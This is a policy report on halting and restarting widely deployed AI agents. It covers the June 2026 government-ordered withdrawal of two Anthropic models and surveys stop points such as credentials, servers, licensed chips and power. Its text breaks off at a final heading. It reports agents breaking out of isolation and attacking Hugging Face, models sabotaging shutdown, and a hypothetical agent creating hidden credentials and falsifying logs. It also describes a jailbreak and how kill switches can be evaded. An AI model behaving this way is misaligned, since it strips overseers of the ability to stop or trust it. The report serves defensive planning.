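# Planning a coordinated halt and safe restart of widely deployed AI systems

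## AI agents in infrastructure and what a halt would involve

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence model connected to software that lets it act on other computer systems with limited human involvement. Agents write and repair software, handle office work, and have begun to take on tasks in electricity utilities and other essential services. A halt is a deliberate suspension of agents by people who intend to restart them. A serious fault or a loss of control could force a halt of many agents at once, across separately managed firms and in services the public cannot go without for long. A plan has to cover the restart as well as the shutdown, because a service that stopped safely can still fail when everything restarts at once. Most of the useful precedents come from outside AI, such as the closure of US airspace in September 2001 and the recovery of power grids after blackouts. The closest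 precedent within AI is Anthropic's withdrawal of two of its models from all users in June 2026.

### From request to action

Most agents are built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text but takes no other action on its own. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, gives the example of email. When someone asks a model to send an email, the model only produces a request, and a second piece of software, which holds the email account, sends the email. This second piece is the agent program, which calls the model, holds the passwords and keys, and performs the actions the model requests. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, calls this layer the "harness" and reports that a good one can matter as much as the model for what the whole system can do.

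Many products are loosely called "agents." *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent only if it works from a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, makes at least three calls to outside tools on its own, and has permission to change things on a computer as well as read them.

Suppose an electricity utility uses an agent to schedule its repair crews. The utility set the agent up in software from ServiceNow, a company that sells workflow systems to businesses. The model is Anthropic's Claude, which runs on servers belonging to Amazon Web Services. The firms are real and the arrangement is invented. One night a storm brings down a line, and the following happens:

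1. The utility's outage system notices that several hundred meters have gone silent and alerts the agent program.
2. The agent program assembles a text containing the outage, the list of crews on duty and the utility's rules, and sends it to Claude.
3. Claude replies with a request to run an optimizer, which is conventional software that searches for the best schedule. EPRI (2025), the US electricity industry's research institute, describes a scheduling system of this sort that uses NVIDIA's cuOpt. It weighs the order of tasks, crew availability, distance, weather and regulation, and recalculates when conditions change.
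4. The agent program runs the optimizer and returns the result. Claude then requests a booking for crew 7, and the agent program enters it in the work-order system with the utility's password.
5. A message reaches the crew's tablet and the crew sets off. The agent program also texts customers an estimated repair time and schedules a check on progress for an hour later.

Anthropic controls the model, Amazon the servers it runs on, ServiceNow the agent program, and NVIDIA the optimizer's code. The utility controls the passwords, the work-order system and the crews. If Anthropic withdrew Claude two minutes after the booking, crew 7 would still be driving, customers would still expect power at the stated time, and the progress check would still start, with no model to call. The utility comes closest to being able to stop everything, since it can cancel the passwords and radio the crew, but it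 has no control over the same model at a neighboring utility. Perez treats this division as the central difficulty with agents, since the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop only part of the system.

### Where agents are in use

Nobody has a good count of agents in infrastructure. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 prominent agents from public sources and correspondence with developers, and they list which domains agents operate in as one of the basic questions that still lack a clear answer. The firmest general statement is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which six cyber agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) wrote together. It opens by stating that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical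 capabilities". CISA (2026), the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, repeated the point when it announced the document on May 1, 2026. Neither the document nor the announcement gives figures or names an operator.

Energy has the best public record of agent use, though much of it is promotional. DISTRIBUTECH's *The Digital Workforce for Grid Reliability*, the notice for a 2026 conference session sponsored by IBM, describes how the utility TECO is building agents into its grid operations. Their tasks include gathering evidence of compliance with a cybersecurity rule and giving maintenance teams recommendations and background for work orders. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, from a company that sells software to grid operators, reports on a 2026 panel where California's grid operator and two research institutes compared field experience. Electricity Forum's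 *Designing the AI-Augmented Utility Workforce*, a trade article, goes further, describing agents that rank repairs and prepare plans after an outage, much as in the crew example. These pages show that agents have reached utilities, but they are weak evidence that any agent opens or closes a circuit breaker without a person's approval. The difference matters for a halt because paperwork and advice are far easier to suspend than switching.

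Even less is documented about agents in telecoms, finance, health, transport and government, where it is easier to find out what agents could do than what operators allow them to do. Perez cites a survey of agent security in which the same agent design can read a calendar, monitor a patient through a wearable sensor or send commands to industrial controllers. Firms in any of these sectors can buy general-purpose agents. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed, 13 are business workflow tools, and they cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents.

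Dependence can also be indirect. Microsoft has a system of more than 100 agents that looks for security flaws, and according to the Australian Signals Directorate, the system has helped find some in the networking and login components of Windows. A hospital that runs Windows therefore relies a little on agents even if it has none of its own. Anyone planning a halt should treat these sectors' dependence on agents as unknown rather than assume it is low.

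### What the Five Eyes guidance says about reversibility

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Yet its opening refers to agents being used in mission-critical work, and this gap between advice and practice is one reason to plan for a halt. The guidance concludes that organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

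Organisations should sort an agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require human approval for those where an error would do serious damage, such as deleting critical records. The designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. People should be able to interrupt a task while it runs and reverse it afterwards. Developers should keep earlier versions so that they can return an agent to "known-good" behaviour. In uncertain situations, an agent should by default stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer.

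These rules are sensible for one organisation with one misbehaving agent but fit a wide halt less well. Returning the scheduling agent to last week's version restores the agent but leaves crew 7 on the wrong road. Passing uncertain cases to a reviewer works when a few arrive each hour, but if every agent in a utility stops at once, the reviewers must take on the whole workload. The guidance includes an instruction for organisations to rehearse how they would detect, contain and recover from the compromise of an agent, but it has no procedure for many organisations stopping together or for the order in which they should restart.

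### What could call for a halt

The mildest case is a faulty update, where a supplier changes one part and a working agent starts making mistakes. For example, a new version of the model might treat the utility's priority code 1 as the lowest priority and send crews to street lights before a hospital. Restoring the previous version fixes the problem, so the halt can be short if someone notices the fault and the party that controls the version agrees to reverse the update. In the crew example, that party is Anthropic or ServiceNow, and the utility can only request the change.

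A flaw that many deployments share is worse, because there may be no good version to go back to. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email. If a particular hidden instruction works on one model, it may well work at the same time on agents in unrelated organisations, such as a bank, a ministry and a utility. How well it carries over depends on each agent program, since a program with narrow permissions will block actions that one with broad permissions would carry out.

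In mass misuse, the agents work as designed but serve malicious users. The Five Eyes agencies warned in June 2026 that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and makes attacks faster and more complex, as The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports. Suspending the model that the attackers favour also takes it away from every legitimate user, and may be less effective than it seems. The Australian Signals Directorate finds that a capable agent program running mid-range models can match the results of the best models, so determined attackers can switch to another model.

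Loss of control has no agreed definition. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) finds that existing definitions disagree even on whether control can be regained. It proposes three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is very damaging and difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example. A halt and restart plan would help with the first two. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues also argue that solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, would not remove the need for emergency plans, because ordinary malfunctions would still occur.

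According to Perez, in July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, set up a message board and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents. Hugging Face could therefore defend itself immediately, but during those four days nobody could have said which model or company to halt.

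Agents may also resist being shut down. Perez reports an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues with over 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those scenarios were artificial, and a benchmark built from realistic, harmless situations found a rate of shutdown resistance closer to 16%. Even 16% is too high for a plan that relies only on telling the model to stop. It is better to target the agent program, because it is conventional software and cancelling its passwords works whatever text the model produces.

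### How much to stop

The scope of a halt is how much it suspends. There are four scopes, and each costs more than the one before.

The narrowest halt stops one kind of action. The utility's agent keeps proposing schedules, but a person has to enter every booking. This slows the work somewhat but has few other drawbacks, and it suits a fault that people understand.

Halting one model suspends a particular version of Claude wherever it runs. Some agent programs can then switch to another model and continue the work, even though that model may not have been tested for the job. Whoever orders the halt has to decide whether that is acceptable.

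A halt of one provider suspends everything that company supplies, whether it makes models, as Anthropic does, or agent programs, as ServiceNow does. It makes sense when the company itself has suffered a breach or when nobody can tell which of its products is at fault.

The widest halt would cover all agents in a sector or a country, which poses a different kind of difficulty. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who considers a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" and a global one "an almost impossible thing to do". The difficulty of a national halt falls somewhere between the two. A national halt would also stop agents that do protective work. Hugging Face relied partly on its own agents to defend against an attack in July, and an order to suspend every agent would have switched them off during the attack. A blanket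 halt therefore needs a list of exceptions written in advance.

### A halt and a pause in development

Public debate in 2026 has mostly concerned how to limit AI development. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to slow the development of automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordinated checkpoints on capability, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez, who recounts both episodes, points out that such proposals do not settle how to stop a system already in operation.

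A pause in development stops companies from training more capable models, but agents already deployed keep working. A halt suspends those agents and still allows training. A pause delays future benefits, whereas a halt takes away tools that control rooms and hospital wards already use, so harm can begin within minutes. A halt therefore needs substitutes for the suspended agents and a plan for restarting them, which a pause does not require in the same way.

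### The stages of a complete plan

Existing rules concentrate on the moment of stopping, when they deal with the matter at all. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. A complete plan has seven stages:

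1. Detect. Someone recognises that agents are causing harm or are about to, and forms a view of which ones.
2. Order. A person or body with the authority to do so decides on a halt and its scope, and the order reaches everyone who must act on it.
3. Stop in sequence. Operators suspend agents in an order that brings each system to a safe state, a condition in which it can stay stopped without the stop itself causing harm. They also deal with unfinished actions, such as crew 7's journey.
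4. Run without AI. People or simpler software take over, which is known as fallback operation, and keep each service at or above a minimum level fixed in advance. For the utility, that could mean dispatchers with radios who send crews only to hospitals and dangerous fallen lines.
5. Reopen. A responsible body decides that particular agents may return to service, and on what conditions.
6. Restart. Operators bring systems back in an order that respects what each one needs from the others. The scheduling agent is no use before the outage system that feeds it.
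7. Rebuild load. Operators let work return gradually, because the backlog from the halt arrives on top of normal demand. A scheduling agent that comes back to three days of unrepaired faults, all marked urgent, faces a harder night than the one on which it stopped.

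## Two Anthropic models withdrawn and restored in June 2026

Anthropic withdrew two of its newest models from all users in a single evening in June 2026, on a US government order. It restored them 19 days later. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news analysis, this was the first time government intervention had suspended general access to a model. The episode included most stages of a halt, but officials and the company worked out the conditions for a restart only after the models were off.

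Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which the company considered better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block those that appear to ask for or give help with hacking.

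### Nine hours on June 12

Researchers at Amazon, which is both an investor in Anthropic and a seller of its models, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Events moved quickly the next day (all times are US Eastern):

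- At 1 pm the government telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. This is an Anthropic source's account in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The deadline passed with both models still running.
- At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.
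- At 8:50 pm Anthropic posted the suspension on its status page, as IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) records.
- At 9:26 pm Amazon Web Services announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).
- At 9:59 pm the model stopped answering a software developer, Simon Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. He had been running a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. The call at 9:57 went through and the next one failed.

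The shutdown came four hours and 38 minutes after the letter, according to Willison's log, and about nine hours after the first call. The cutoff itself was abrupt, so most of that time probably went to argument, legal review and telling partners such as Amazon. Nine hours was tolerable when the danger was that somebody might misuse the models, but a shutdown would have to be faster if agents were already doing damage.

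The halt also took little time because Anthropic cooperated. It had refused to withdraw the models voluntarily, but after receiving the letter it complied the same evening, while objecting publicly. The case is weak evidence of how long a halt would take if a company went to court first or was outside US jurisdiction.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export." The order therefore covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time.

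Agents make the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests come from internal tools and autonomous agents, with no person logging in. A foreign employee may use a model through one of these without the supplier knowing that the employee exists. Anthropic could be certain of complying only by switching both models off.

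The government may have wanted the models offline for everyone. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to come offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. By this account, officials never meant to leave American users connected, and the wording about nationality came from the law they chose to use.

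The halt stopped only two models, while Anthropic's others, including the older Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. A narrower halt would have blocked only the disputed behaviour, which was using the jailbreak to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic eventually did almost exactly that with a new classifier, which did not yet exist on June 12.

### The dispute over the reason

The public case for the order came mostly from officials' remarks. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei declined, and the government acted "reluctantly." An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because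 they were less capable than Mythos.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, testified in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Officials may have had a second motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

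Anthropic disputed the evidence and the procedure that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any jailbreak.

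Anthropic added that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, and that probably no company could prevent every narrow one. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by statute. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

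Later testing supported part of Anthropic's case. The company acknowledged on June 30 that Fable 5 had once written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model it tested could do the same, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This comparison is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were harmless. It is weaker evidence about what a more skilled attacker could have gotten from Fable 5 with the same technique, which was closer to what worried officials. Outside specialists mostly sided with Anthropic, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order.

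### What users met

Willison's failed call returned the error "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8." Users of Anthropic's own applications could switch to Opus manually. Automated systems fared worse if they hadn't been programmed to handle a model becoming unavailable. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) describes developers finding automated work stopped partway through and companies hurrying to substitute rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

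The fullest account of what happened to running agents comes from Gene Kim, who writes books on keeping large software systems reliable, as retold by the publisher Tim O'Reilly. Kim had several long-lived agents managing his messages, his calendar and about 50 collections of code. He had written most of the code over two months and finished the system with Fable 5's help. When Fable 5 became unavailable, two of the agents switched to Opus 4.8 mid-conversation. Kim declared an emergency and shut off the scheduled jobs one by one, but one still ran at 3 a.m.

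Most of what went wrong did not look like a failure. One agent was running on Opus but signed its log entries as Fable all day. A change marked "ratified" went into the main code although nobody had ratified it, and the monitoring dashboard stayed green throughout. Opus also had trouble with the tools Fable had built. The main tool's outdated help message listed a working command as missing. Fable used to check the code and run the command anyway, but Opus relied on the message and stopped.

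Kim recovered within a few hours, largely because he found instructions that Fable had drafted but never filed. He had expected to lose easy access to Fable later in the month and was one day into a ten-day plan to test whether Opus could run everything from written instructions alone.

This was one man's personal system, and nobody's safety depended on it. The same kind of switch would matter more in a utility, where a crew-scheduling agent would go on booking crews and dispatchers would have no obvious sign that a different, untested model was making the choices. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check their validation procedures and any rules for their sector before moving work to a substitute.

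The best-documented business complaint is a lawsuit that Legion LegalTech filed against the government on June 23. The California company makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the plaintiff's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. The same article reports that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them.

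None of these accounts describes an interruption to electricity, medical care or payments. That is only mildly reassuring, because the models had been public for just three days and few organisations could have depended on them yet. Users could also fall back on Opus 4.8. Withdrawing every Claude model after years of use would leave them without that fallback.

### Negotiating the return

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency judged its changes inadequate and asked for more. Agency heads then approved the revised safeguards one after another.

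The main change was an improved classifier trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure does not measure resistance to jailbreaks in general. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 handles it instead.

The new safeguards caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no rate. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If CAISI thought so of the old ones too, it is unclear which result changed the government's mind. Fox Business also reported, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that it was unclear what specific change or assurance had led officials to lift the controls.

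### Who regained access first

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to the company's own foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. They included operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards returned before the one built for the public because the government could name and vet its users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time."

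The government withdrew all the controls on June 30. On July 1, Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 through its own applications and its direct service for developers, and promised to provide it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible.

Access to Fable 5 through Amazon's platform was only partly restored at first. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, records a test at 2:50 am Eastern on July 1 in which one way of calling the model worked and two others returned errors. Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* reports that one of those two was working by July 5, but only after the tester changed a separate data-retention setting. A customer's agent could therefore still be unable to reach Fable 5 after the customer had read that it was back. Foreign organisations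 that had used Mythos waited longer, and on July 3 Axios still described the timing for allied countries as uncertain.

### New conditions of use

Fable 5 was the same model as before, but it behaved slightly differently. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, a notice from the hosting company Vercel, Zheng (2026) warned customers that routine coding might trigger the new classifiers and advised them to name backup models in advance. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained of worse coding performance and blocked questions about basic biology. An agent that had worked well on June 11 could therefore need retesting on July 1, even if its owner had changed nothing.

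Anthropic also changed the price. Before the halt, it had included Fable 5 in several paid plans until June 22. When the model returned, the company let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until July 7, a date it later moved to July 12, and announced that use after that would require credits. Data retention was already a condition at launch. GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, told its customers on June 9 that Anthropic would keep their requests and the model's replies for up to 30 days to detect abuse.

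Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a jailbreak is, based on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale might have narrowed the argument on June 12, when the two sides had no agreed measure of severity. Deciding when a suspended model is safe enough to return would still require separate tests.

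On July 17, after the models were restored, a small billing failure wrongly required users to have credits and stopped them from selecting Fable 5 (Pingoru, *Anthropic incident*, 2026). Anthropic applied a fix within 16 minutes and closed the incident after 71 minutes.

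## Where a running agent can be stopped

Anthropic's halt in June acted only on the models and left the agent programs that called them running. Anyone planning a wider halt needs more places to interrupt a running agent, and has to know who controls each one and what keeps running after a stop there.

Three works from autumn 2026 describe where a running agent can be stopped. Perez lists six places: the model, the interfaces through which the agent program uses tools, the server that runs the agent program, the servers that run the model, the processors inside them, and the power supply. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges the possible responses as a ladder from detection (rung 1) to disconnection from the electricity grid (rung 6), which is the costliest and least precise. *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from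 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), points out that both narrow and broad actions are possible at each level. A network operator can block one internet address or thousands, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

The table below combines the three. It adds network connections, which are on the ladder but not among Perez's six sites, and omits rung 1 because detection alone doesn't stop an agent. The speeds are rough estimates that assume the controller is willing and already has the necessary controls in place. The order of the rows is not a shutdown sequence.

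| Stop site | Who controls it | Speed | What stops, and what keeps going | Who else is hit | Narrow and broad versions | Ladder rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Model provider | Seconds to minutes | No new requests from the model; actions it has already requested go ahead | From one customer to all of them | Block one account; withdraw the model | 3 |
| Interfaces to tools | Deployer, and the owner of each tool | Minutes, given a full list of credentials | The agent loses that tool; it may retry or find another route | People and programs sharing the account | Cancel one key; cancel all of them | 2 |
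| Agent program's server | Deployer or cloud company | Minutes | The program stops; it can start again elsewhere | Other programs on the server | Stop one program; shut down the server | 4 |
| Model's servers | Model provider, often through a cloud company | Minutes to hours | The model answers nobody; agent programs keep running | All users of those servers | Shut down one group of servers; shut down all | 3 or 4 |
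| Network connections | Internet carriers, exchanges, data center operators | Hours or more | Outside traffic stops; computing inside the building continues | Everyone on the same connection | Block one address; cut off a site | 2 if voluntary, 5 if compelled |
| Processors | Data center operator now; chip maker or regulator under some proposals | Minutes for an operator; up to a full renewal period for a licence | Computing on those chips stops; copies elsewhere continue | Every job sharing the chips | Disconnect one chip; disable a whole class | 4 for an operator |
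| Power supply | Utility, grid operator or data center | Seconds to disconnect; possibly days until backup runs out | Computing stops once backup power fails; earlier actions stand | The whole building, and possibly the grid | Cut one rack; cut the site | 6 for the grid |

### The model and its servers

The model provider can stop an agent most easily. It can refuse one customer's requests, block one kind of request with a classifier, or withdraw the model from everyone. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that restricting access like this could deal with a malicious person using a commercial model. If an agent has escaped without its deployer noticing, stopping it may require several broader measures at once and more coordination among the companies that control those measures.

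Shutting down the model's servers affects customers in much the same way as refusing their requests. It is cruder and takes longer to undo, so it makes most sense when the provider no longer trusts its software to refuse them.

Neither measure affects what the model has already requested. If Claude asked to book crew 7 a second before the cutoff, the utility's agent program would still enter the booking. The measures also don't stop an agent whose program can switch to another model.

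### The agent program and its tools

The deployer, in this case the utility, can stop the scheduling agent by shutting down the server that runs the agent program. This works whichever model the agent uses and doesn't affect Claude's other customers. However, cloud systems commonly restart a failed program on another machine within seconds, so someone has to disable the automatic restart first. If the utility rents the agent program as a service, the supplier may be the only one able to do this.

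Cutting off a single tool is less disruptive but easier to get around. Perez notes that the agent may retry, substitute another tool or send the task through a different channel. A scheduling agent that can no longer enter bookings might text the crew directly, which is worse than a booking because the dispatchers would have no record of it.

Perez lists six places where a running agent can be stopped. For groups of agents, the list should also include the channel they use to communicate. The OpenAI test agents that escaped in July exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not change. Closing that store would have cut off this channel but left each agent running.

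A stop mechanism at any of these sites must work whether or not the agent cooperates, and it must verify who is giving the order. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

### Cancelling an agent's credentials

Cancelling an agent program's credentials, meaning its passwords, keys and temporary passes, stops it from acting even while it runs, because other systems refuse its requests. For the utility's scheduling agent, the work would go roughly like this:

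1. Staff look up every account the agent uses. It has one in the work-order system and another with the text-message service, plus a key for calling Claude.
2. They remove its permission to create credentials. Otherwise the program could replace each key as it lost it.
3. They disable the accounts, which prevents new logins.
4. They cancel the long-lived keys, including any that renew a login automatically.
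5. They end the sessions already open. Some services accept a temporary pass without checking with the system that issued it, so a pass can keep working until it expires, often an hour later. To stop it sooner, the service at the other end has to block the agent itself.
6. They watch the logs. Refused attempts show that the cancellation is working, and a successful one reveals access that the list missed.

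Commercial products can automate part of this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but such a product can only block credentials it knows about.

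Everything after step 1 depends on the list being complete. In an invented case from Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs the agent in a shared data center. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's own billing account and gives the firm falsified logs. By the time anyone notices, nobody has a full list of its access, and cancelling the known credentials leaves the rest working.

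The case is hypothetical, but Colgan and colleagues report that agents in testing have already acquired and used credentials, tokens and accounts that their operators didn't know about. A list can also be incomplete for innocent reasons, which may be why one of Gene Kim's scheduled jobs kept running after his shutdown in June. In a large organisation, employees may connect agents to company systems through their own logins. Security staff then see only an employee at work, and cancelling the login also locks out the employee.

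A useful inventory lists, for each agent, the person responsible, the model and its possible substitutes, the servers, every account and key, and whether the agent can create more. It also includes a phone number for each outside company that controls part of the system, and somebody has to update it whenever an agent gains a permission. An organisation that compiles its first inventory during an emergency will have to rely on logs that a misbehaving agent may have altered.

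### Identifiers and registries

An inventory covers one organisation, so a bank that receives a payment request from outside needs another way to tell whether an agent sent it, and which one. Perez cites two proposals by Alan Chan and colleagues. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for AI systems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes separate channels for agents' traffic, which a provider could "shut down" while leaving human channels open.

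Agent identifiers and a separate channel for agents would together make a halt much more selective. If each agent's request carried an identifier that pointed to a responsible company, a bank could refuse one agent or every agent built on a faulty model. With a separate channel, it could refuse all agents and still serve people. Without either, the bank has to guess from patterns of behaviour, and it will block some customers and miss some agents.

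A registry would link each identifier to an owner and a means of contact. Perez also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield (2026) in which registration could be suspended. Suspension would have a practical effect only if banks, cloud companies and other services checked the registry before accepting an agent's requests.

Identifiers work best for agents whose owners want to comply. An agent using a stolen human login would have no identifier, and a malicious operator would leave it off. Identifiers would still be valuable in a halt caused by a faulty update or a shared flaw, where most owners would cooperate and the main difficulty would be finding the affected agents.

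### Models on customers' own machines

A provider can withdraw a model only from servers it controls. Many models are available as weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run a copy that the developer cannot cut off. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) warn that once powerful weights reach the public or malicious actors, preventing their use becomes very difficult.

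Companies can also license a closed model and run it privately, as a firm did in Colgan and colleagues' hacking case. The licence limited what the firm could build and sell but gave the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. A model-level shutdown would therefore have failed even if the developer had cooperated.

Running a local copy of the model can make it easier for a single utility to stop its agent. The utility owns the servers for both the model and the agent program, so its staff can switch off both without calling Anthropic or Amazon. Local copies make a national halt harder, because every owner would have to receive the order and carry it out. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the machines running these copies are more numerous, smaller and harder to find than the data centers that trained the model.

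Barnett and colleagues list some technical remedies, such as models that run only on particular hardware. They rate this idea's technological readiness as low, which they define as having no working prototype. Even if it became practical, it would not affect copies already in circulation.

### Processors that need renewed permission

Some researchers propose building the stop into the processors. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an operating licence for advanced AI chips. A security module on each chip would hold a licence key that expires after a set period. The chip would stop working unless the chip maker or a regulator renewed the key.

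A licensed chip stops unless somebody renews its permission. Perez observes that this reverses the default at most stop sites, where an agent runs until somebody intervenes. A halt would not require anyone to reach the building or persuade its operator, and it would cover privately held models running on licensed chips.

The length of the licence determines how quickly chips stop after a regulator refuses to renew it. With a monthly licence, a regulator that refused renewal today might wait almost a month for the last chips to stop. With an hourly licence, they would stop within the hour, but a fault in the renewal system could shut down healthy data centers just as quickly. The chip also has no obvious way to distinguish the utility's scheduling agent from a hospital's image-analysis software on the same machine, so refusing a licence would stop both.

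In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated controls built into chips as low in readiness. They gave a high rating to controls that data centers apply themselves, including switches that disable chips, and saw no technological hurdle there. Axios is more optimistic about built-in controls and reports that versions already exist, though the think tank says they need hardening against determined attempts to get around them. Both accounts could be right if the basic parts exist but a tamper-resistant system does not. Either way, processors already sold without a suitable module would stay outside the scheme unless their owners could add one. A halt in the near future could more realistically rely on data center operators than on controls built into chips.

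### Cutting the power

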